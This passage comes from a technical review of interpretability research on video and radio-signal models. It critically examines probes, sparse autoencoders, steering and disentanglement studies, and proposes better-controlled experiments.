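A result like the one on MVP therefore shows that the encoder kept the necessary evidence, but the probe may have done the classification. If the encoder had stored the classification along a direction, the linear probe should have found it. The V-JEPA models' linear scores of 43–48% are above chance, so part of the classification may be stored that way. These scores also look worse than Joseph and colleagues' results partly because a pair counts as correct only if both clips are right. A probe that is right on about 70% of single clips, with independent errors, gets both right only about 49% of the time.

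As a control, Punzo and colleagues trained the attention probe on V-JEPA with shuffled labels, and its MVP score fell from 95% to 10%. That makes leakage between the training and test clips unlikely. But any probe trained on meaningless labels should fail on new clips, so the result doesn't show whether the original score came from V-JEPA's representations or from what the probe itself learned. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of V-JEPA would be more informative.

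Repeating a single frame throughout each test clip cut V-JEPA's MVP score to 11%, and shuffling the frames cut it to 72%. The probe needs several frames, but it hadn't been retrained on altered clips, so their unfamiliarity may also have lowered its scores. On IntPhys2, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's attention score. That probe's plausibility judgments seem to depend on what appears in the frames, whatever their order.

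No training method was clearly best. The IntPhys2 scores come from only 51 test scenes, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Most of the differences between models on that benchmark are therefore too small to interpret.

### Turning embeddings into symbols

One way to stop the probe from doing too much is to train it without labels. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried this on V-JEPA 2. The encoder stays frozen, and a small quantizer learns to replace each patch embedding with one of eight symbols:

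1. Project the 1,024 numbers in the embedding to 256 and scale the result to length 1.
2. Compare it with eight learned reference vectors and assign the symbol of the closest one.
3. Give each video the symbol that most of its patches received.
4. Check whether videos of different actions tend to get different symbols.

The quantizer isn't given the names of the actions, so Liu argues that any match between symbols and actions must come from the encoder. Withholding the names is a reasonable safeguard against a probe that learns the answers, but it doesn't show that the encoder learned anything about physics. A quantizer applied to an untrained network, or even to raw pixels, might also separate an outdoor archery range from a bowling alley.

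The results are weak. All five actions mostly received the same symbol. Archery got symbol 5 nearly every time and bowling about 90% of the time, but with only nine or ten videos per action, that is a difference of one video. Kite flying and high jumping produced the same statistics, presumably because one video differed there too. Marching varied more, with about three videos in ten receiving other symbols. But if three such videos were distributed at random among ten marching videos and ten archery videos, all three would be marching videos about one time in ten.

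Liu reports p-values below 0.001 because the calculation treats patches from the same video as independent, a problem Liu acknowledges. Liu also reports that the symbols carry millions of times more information about actions than a random-noise baseline. That ratio is so large almost entirely because the baseline was practically zero and a constant (10⁻⁸) was added to avoid dividing by zero. Liu interprets the shared symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned physics common to all the actions, but eight symbols may be too few to tell the actions apart.

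### Sparse features that flicker

Before sparse autoencoders were applied to video, researchers visualised or clustered the internal features of video networks, as Matthew Kowal and colleagues did in 2024. According to Joseph and colleagues, this kind of work found that many video models were strongly biased towards static appearance.

SAE features seem to have a similar bias. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on DINOv2 and VideoMAE, using clips of people handling objects. Some features responded to flat surfaces, and one responded to a hand pushing something off a table. But on average, only 1.36 of the eight clips that activated a feature most showed the same action, where the minimum is one, so most of these features don't represent actions in any simple sense.

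The features were also unstable over time. A top-k SAE selects active features separately for each patch, so a small change between frames can replace one feature with another. A feature for a pushing hand might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. The average correlation between values in consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original DINOv2 embeddings and 0.277 for the SAE features. Training the SAE to keep features similar in neighbouring frames could raise its correlation to 0.462, but the share of variance it explained fell from 45% to 28%.

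In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related loss in networks that predict traffic scenes and plan a car's actions. In one comparison, SAEs explained 59% of the variance in the embeddings but only 33% of the variance in the changes between consecutive observations. Blocks of up to four directions, which also combined information from neighbouring patches, explained 67% and 46%. However, each patch could use either 64 features or 64 blocks, so the blocks could use up to four times as many numbers.

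Dokme and Vishwanath also found a problem with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's top examples are. VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.35 when each encoder was used to measure the similarity of its own clips. When CLIP was used for both, every score was close to 0.68. The original gap therefore came largely from using different encoders to measure similarity. The CLIP scores may not be informative either, since randomly chosen clips might score nearly as high.

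The study's random control gave much the same result as the earlier ones on language models. An SAE with fixed random decoder directions was about as useful for recognising actions as an ordinary one (19.6% against 19.7% accuracy), although it reconstructed the embeddings much less accurately.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) looked for features in V-JEPA 2 that mark the moment when a person changes an object, for example by cutting or bending it. A classifier using SAE features detected such changes slightly better than one using the original embeddings (AUROC 0.751 against 0.702, where 0.5 is chance). But the SAE classifier had 16 times as many inputs and was trained differently, and the result comes from a single split of the data.

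Tjitrahardja then inspected the ten features whose activation rose most around the annotated moment of change. Five received tentative descriptions, each based on five clips, such as a hand shifting its hold on an object. A feature's peak time was only weakly related to the time of the change, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.15. These features may respond to hand activity in general and not to the change itself.

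### Changing what a video model does

Steering should give stronger evidence than probing, but only if the researcher measures something other than the output of the probe used to make the edit. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) fitted a plausibility probe to layer 5 of a small VideoMAE, added the probe's direction to the embeddings, and read the result with the same probe. The probe then classified every clip as impossible, or every clip as possible when Alam reversed the sign.

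This outcome was guaranteed, because adding αw/‖w‖ to the embedding h raises the probe's score, w·h + b, by α‖w‖ whatever the network represents. Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concludes that the physics representation is located at or before layer 5. But changing a later layer can't affect a probe that reads layer 5. The probe was also only 70.1% accurate at layer 5, compared with 69.8% at the first layer, so this model shows no clear emergence zone.

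Video generators allow a better test, because people can watch the result. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied the generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and projectiles. They then added noise and probed the generators' activations as the models tried to remove it. Linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity. For gravity and launch angle, R² was 0.40 to 0.69 higher than for a probe on the generator's input, even when the input was almost clean.

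Kneifl and colleagues say that the generators construct this information, but it is more careful to say that they make it easier to read, as the later layers of an image classifier do with an object's name. The information was also concentrated around the moving ball. A probe on the 1–2% of tokens covering the ball did better than a probe on all the tokens, which fits the idea that patches help to keep objects separate.

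Adding direction-of-motion probes back into the generators' activations could reverse the way the ball rolled in the generated video. This worked with probes fitted to the full set of activations rather than to an average over tokens. It is better causal evidence than either encoder experiment provides, although it covers only one property in a very simple scene.

Two other studies edit dictionary features. Tao and colleagues changed blocks in one driving model and prevented simulated collisions that would have been the car's fault, but only in two scenes they had chosen from the data used to fit their method. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to remove unwanted concepts from text-to-video generators, and reports doing so more accurately than the best earlier method.

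EraseSAE reserves a group of features for each concept rather than discovering where the concept is stored. It uses the generator's own attention to the concept's name to mark where in the video the concept appears, and training penalises the reserved features for being active anywhere else. A second group of features learns to represent the background. Because training created the readable parts, the method's success supports building them in this way more than it supports the idea that generators already have neat directions for concepts.

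### Unseen pairings of objects and motions

Researchers could test recombination properly by training a generator on rolling balls and sliding cubes, then asking it for a sliding ball. None of the studies above does this. The closest evidence is from Kneifl and colleagues, whose probes for motion still worked to some extent when they changed the background, the viewpoint, or the shape and number of objects. For instance, a probe fitted to rolling balls could read the motion of a can. The generators therefore represent motion in a way that is partly independent of the object. But although the probe wasn't fitted to rolling cans, a large generator has probably been trained on many videos of them.

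The quality of generated videos doesn't show whether a model's representations are readable or recombinable. Kneifl and colleagues describe several benchmarks in which videos looked realistic but broke physical rules. A generator might break these rules because it can't combine a familiar object with a familiar motion, or because it never learned the motion correctly.

Small video generators trained on simulated mechanics would suit the test because researchers choose every training clip. Kang and colleagues have used this set-up to study physical laws. Researchers could use ten shapes and ten motions, leave out 20 of the 100 pairings, and measure the shape and path in each generated video with tracking software. If the model failed, they should check whether it copied the most similar training clip, for example by turning a ball into a cube partway through. The results on images suggest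 such copying is likely, because an object and its motion affect the same pixels.

Some pairings should also change how the object moves. A blue ball can move exactly as a red one does, but a cube pushed down a slope slides or tumbles where a ball rolls. A generator that just added "rolling" to "cube" would produce the wrong video. Comparing pairings that change the motion with pairings that don't would show whether a model merely attaches motions to objects or represents how shape affects motion.

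### Curves, but no compact axes

Of the four views, the motion results best fit the one that places meaning in regions and curves. The ring of preferred directions appeared in a large encoder that nobody had trained to represent angles. A linear probe can still read the angle, so people who think meaning lies in directions can describe the ring as a low-dimensional subspace with many copies. But the evidence weighs against the stricter idea that one sparse direction represents each motion. Single neurons are readable in that each responds most strongly to a particular angle, but changing one neuron doesn't change the direction of the motion.

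The fourth view, that readable parts appear only where training puts them, looks too strong for motion, since V-JEPA 2 was trained without labels for speed or direction. It may still be right about recombination, which probes on familiar objects can't test. Nobody has yet shown that V-JEPA 2 uses the ring. Researchers could test this by comparing curved and straight edits, as in the experiment with the car in the valley, and reading the results from V-JEPA 2's predictor.

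## Evidence from radio signals

People can see whether a ball rolls the right way in a generated video, but they can't perceive radio waves. When plotted, ten recordings that activate the same feature look like ten pairs of jagged lines, with one line in each pair for I and one for Q. An expert can recognise some patterns in a spectrogram, but usually not the slight distortion that distinguishes one transmitter from another of the same model.

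One advantage of radio is that engineers understand what shapes the signal. The main factors are the modulation (the scheme for encoding a message in the wave), the transmitter's hardware, the channel (the paths the wave takes to the receiver, including reflections) and the receiver's position. In a simulation, researchers know all of these exactly, so they can compare a feature with a physical quantity instead of asking people what the feature looks like.

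### Using physics as the answer key

Suppose a feature seems to represent frequency offset, which arises because the oscillators in a transmitter and a receiver never match perfectly. The offset makes the phase of the received signal rotate steadily. At 100 hertz, it rotates by 36 degrees every millisecond. Software can add an offset to any recording by rotating each sample, without changing the message or the modulation. If the feature does represent frequency offset, its value should change with the added offset on new recordings and stay the same when the software changes only the noise.

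A feature can differ slightly from the physical value because the difference improves the model's output. In *Discovery of unobservable parameters via physical embedding* (2026), a model that restores distorted signals recovered the frequency drift almost perfectly (R² = 0.9986). When noise was low, it made fewer errors in the message than a standard method given the true channel values, even though its estimates of those values were slightly off. The errors in its estimates compensated for approximations elsewhere in the calculation.

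A network can also be designed to output named physical quantities. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, describes a "concept bottleneck" in which one network computes these quantities from I/Q samples and another identifies the modulation from them alone. An engineer can check each quantity, but the second network can use only those that someone thought to include.

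### What radio foundation models learn

A radio foundation model is an encoder pretrained on a large collection of signals so that engineers can adapt it to many tasks. Radio-FM learned from 15 datasets of communication and radar signals by filling in hidden patches of I/Q samples. The final versions were trained with 60% of the patches hidden. After fine-tuning, Radio-FM beat two earlier radio models on 13 of 15 tests.

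Zhou and colleagues claim that the embeddings are well organised and support this with t-SNE plots, which place similar embeddings close together on a page. Signals of the same type formed clusters even before fine-tuning. This suggests that the encoder separates the types, but the plots don't show a feature for any physical property.

Their linear probes are more informative. The probes averaged 44% accuracy across the 15 tests when fitted to small labelled samples. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on samples of the same size gave about 65%, so much of the information the tasks require is not easy to read from the frozen embeddings. Without a score for an untrained encoder, it is unclear how much of the 44% comes from pretraining.

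Other models learn from measurements of the channel instead of the transmitted signal. *Beyond Channel Data* (Vasudevan, Ranjani and colleagues, 2026) fitted small neural networks to frozen embeddings of simulated channels. The networks predicted whether the receiver had a direct line of sight to the base station, how long the signal took to arrive and which antenna beam to use. Networks given embeddings of 64 numbers predicted line of sight and arrival time much better than networks given the raw channel data, especially for antenna configurations missing from pretraining. But the raw data can contain over 27,000 numbers, which makes it much harder to fit a network to a few examples. An untrained encoder with the same output size would be a fairer control.

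Naming features by their position can be misleading. The encoder also received six tokens describing the equipment, such as the antenna layout. For familiar configurations, line of sight could be read from the outputs at these six positions as accurately as from the summary token, although the equipment settings don't specify whether a building is in the way. Attention had presumably copied information about the channel into these positions, much as it moves information between the patches of an image.

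Moon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CHANNEL2WORLD*, trained an encoder to represent a whole environment. They simulated 26,000 environments with different building layouts, each with about 5,000 channel measurements at known positions. Standard signal processing first breaks each measurement into paths, each with an angle of arrival, a delay and a strength, and the encoder receives these paths rather than raw samples. The encoder produces one embedding of the environment from some of the measurements, and this embedding is trained to help predict positions and path strengths for the others.

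Other networks used this embedding, with the encoder frozen, to locate devices and reconstruct the main reflecting surfaces in environments new to the encoder. Because the buildings are simulated, researchers can check the reconstruction against ground truth. The reconstruction shows that the embedding contains information about the reflectors, but not whether any direction in the embedding represents something specific, such as a wall on the left.

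### Separating the transmitter from everything else

Small manufacturing defects give each transmitter a "fingerprint", which security systems can use to recognise devices. The fingerprint is mixed with the effects of the modulation, the channel and the receiver. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint*, trained a network to give each of these factors its own code. The training objective combines five terms:

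1. **Reconstruction:** A diffusion model has to restore the original signal from a noisy copy and the codes.
2. **Decorrelation:** Training penalises the covariance between the codes for different factors.
3. **Separate locations:** A softmax divides each position in a feature map among the factors, and training favours lopsided divisions. With three factors, shares of 98%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.11, compared with 1.10 for equal shares.
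4. **Classification:** Each code has to predict the label of its own factor, such as which transmitter sent the signal.
5. **Confusion:** The network also feeds each code to the classifiers for the other factors, and training rewards it when they are uncertain.

The last term is weaker than it sounds. A classifier trained on transmitter codes may be uncertain about a modulation code simply because the format is unfamiliar. The modulation code could still contain information about the transmitter, which a new probe trained on modulation codes might find.

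The table shows how accurately linear classifiers recovered some of the factors. The VAE column gives the best of five models from the β-VAE family, trained without labels. The next column shows Zhang and colleagues' network without the last two terms, which use labels.

| Dataset and factor | Guessing | Best VAE | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWDER, 4 transmitters | 25% | 25% | 82% | 99.98% |
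| WiSig, 6 transmitters | 17% | 90% | 98% | 99.7% |
| TorchSig-Real, 7 transmitters | 14% | 24% | 39% | 86% |
| TorchSig-Real, 5 modulation types | 20% | 44% | 74% | 92% |
| TorchSig-Real, 7 noise levels | 14% | 60% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Unlike noise, the fingerprint in TorchSig-Real is not easy to recover without labels. The linear classifier's 86% may also be too high, because the network's own classifier identified only 66% of those transmitters in a separate test. One possible explanation is that the linear classifier's test included signals that the encoder had trained on.

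Labels mattered even more for separating the factors. A combined score for recovering and separating them was 0.47 to 0.75 with labels, 0.22 to 0.29 without, and at most 0.19 for the VAEs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine from signals alone which factors a model should extract. This agrees with the theorem about unlabelled data and supports the view that models have to be trained to form readable parts.

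A high score for independence alone means little, because a code can easily get one while containing almost no information about the factors. On POWDER, one VAE scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure of whether each part of the code responds to only one factor, yet its codes predicted the factors barely better than guessing.

### Signals with swapped factors

Zhang and colleagues also exchanged codes between two signals that differed in noise level, modulation and transmitter. The generated signals looked noisier or cleaner as intended, and their amplitudes suited the chosen modulation. A separate classifier usually assigned them to the new transmitter.

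This shows control over the output, but it doesn't test unseen combinations, since Zhang and colleagues don't describe leaving any combination out of training. The classifier could also be responding to a pattern that the generator learned to associate with the transmitter, even if no real device would produce it. Comparing the frequency offset of the generated signals with that of the real transmitter would help check this. The network has no separate code for the message, and Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the generated signals contain meaningful symbols.

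*ALF* (Li, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can change one property of an existing recording. To remove noise, the generator runs the generation process backwards, estimates the recording's labels from the result and regenerates the signal with a lower noise level. For a signal that hops between frequencies, guiding generation with the original recording preserved the order of the hops, while generating a new signal from the same labels did not.

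During training, a middle layer of this generator has to predict the signal's spectrogram. When Li and colleagues decoded that layer, they saw a recognisable hopping pattern, which was unclear in a generator trained without this requirement. But they decoded both generators with a component trained only on the first, so the second may contain the pattern in a form the component can't read.

### Matching short pieces of waveform

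Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models*, explain a device's identity by pointing to parts of its signal. A shapelet is a short waveform that the network learns as a template. Theirs has 13, each covering 8, 16 or 32 samples of both I and Q. The network slides each shapelet along the recording and computes its distance dⱼ from every stretch of the same length. The shapelet's activation is

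a = −Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ)

so the closest matches count most. With distances of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the activation is −1.24. Extra training terms encourage the shapelets to respond to different recordings. A mostly frozen language model, GPT-2 by default, processes the same signal, and the final classifier uses both results.

Different devices activated different combinations of shapelets. To test whether accuracy depends on these matches, Zhao and colleagues blanked out the stretch of signal that matched the most active shapelet. On all the datasets they tried, this reduced accuracy more than blanking out a random stretch of equal length. This is better evidence than a plot of matching curves, though the matched stretches might be the most informative parts of the signal for any method. The shapelets also explain only part of the decision, because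 the language model contributes other features.

Accuracy often dropped sharply when the location, distance or day changed:

| Dataset | Devices | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 71% | 18% |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 97% | 76% |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 100% | 88% |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 25 | 85% | 24% |
| The team's own LoRa recordings | 10 | 68% | 20% |
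| The team's own Bluetooth recordings | 9 | 74% | 79% |

The form of the shapelets may be partly responsible. A slightly longer path can rotate a signal's phase by 90 degrees, which turns an I/Q pair of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The transmitter hasn't changed, but the sample is now 1.4 away from a shapelet that used to match it exactly.

One labelled recording per device from the new conditions raised accuracy to 74% on ORACLE but only to 27% on NetSTAR. The ORACLE result suggests that the embeddings had shifted but still separated the devices. It could also mean that the network matched recordings from the same session rather than recognising the hardware.

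Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked any shapelet to a hardware defect. Simulated transmitters would make it possible to test for such a link. If a shapelet represents a distorting amplifier, for example, its activation should increase with the distortion and stay the same when the frequency offset changes.

### Answers in words

Some systems let an engineer ask questions about a radio recording. *RF-GPT* (Zou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) turns the signal into a spectrogram, processes it with an image encoder and passes the result to a language model. The researchers trained the system on about 120,000 simulated scenes covering six wireless technologies, with 625,000 questions and answers that a text-only language model wrote from descriptions of the simulator's settings.

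The system therefore learned explanations from a writer that had never received the signals. A correct answer shows that the system has extracted something from the spectrogram, but the reason it gives may be general knowledge about the answer. For example, if it labels a signal as FM and explains that the amplitude is constant while the frequency varies, the explanation is true of FM in general and doesn't show what the system used to recognise this recording.

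*Seeing Radio* (2026) shows that a model can produce such explanations without being trained on them. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned only to label signals identified an FM recording and gave a sensible justification. The paper suggests highlighting the visual evidence and testing altered examples. With simulated signals, researchers could change only the property cited in the explanation. If that property is constant amplitude, the model's confidence should fall when the amplitude varies. Such a fall would support the explanation of that one answer, but it would not identify the features inside the encoder.

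### What remains untested

*A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability among the field's main unsolved problems. *Wireless Foundation Models* (Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence for reusable representations varies widely between tasks, and that differences between studies make it hard to tell which design choices help.

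Many existing explanations are saliency or attention maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision or received the most attention. A viewer can usually see what is in the highlighted area of a photograph. But a highlighted burst in a radio signal could matter because of its frequency, timing, strength or distortion, and the map doesn't show which.

No one seems to have applied sparse autoencoders to radio encoders yet. A first study could train one on Radio-FM's embeddings and another on embeddings from an untrained copy, then test how well the simulator's settings predict each feature on new signals. Like comparisons with bird labels, this test would miss features for anything the settings don't describe.

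None of these studies tests whether embeddings of overlapping transmissions add up, although radio would suit such a test because the waves themselves add. It could work as follows:

1. Simulate eight modulation types with the same symbol rate, pulse shape and power. Add them in pairs with random relative phases, then add noise.
2. Hide six of the 28 possible pairs. Average the encoder's embeddings for each of the others, and fit one vector per modulation type plus a constant.
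3. Predict the average embeddings of the hidden pairs.
4. Compare the predictions with those from shuffled labels, from the most similar known pairs and from an untrained encoder.

The power spectra of unrelated signals add on average, so if the pulses weren't matched, a plain spectrum could pass the test without any learning, as downsampling did for sound. Matching the pulses gives all eight types the same average spectrum, so an encoder has to represent something subtler than that spectrum to tell them apart.

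The signals should also have equal power at first. Radio-FM rescales every recording by its average power, so adding a second signal of equal power reduces the first to 71% of its former amplitude. If the second signal is 100 times as powerful, the first falls to about 10%, and its contribution to the embedding may almost disappear.

In a harder version, the two transmissions would occupy neighbouring frequency bands, and the readout would have to identify the modulation in each. As with colours and shapes, a plain sum doesn't preserve which modulation goes with which band, so the encoder would have to bind them. Researchers could leave some pairings out of pretraining as well as the readout's training, because a simulator lets them choose every signal the encoder receives.
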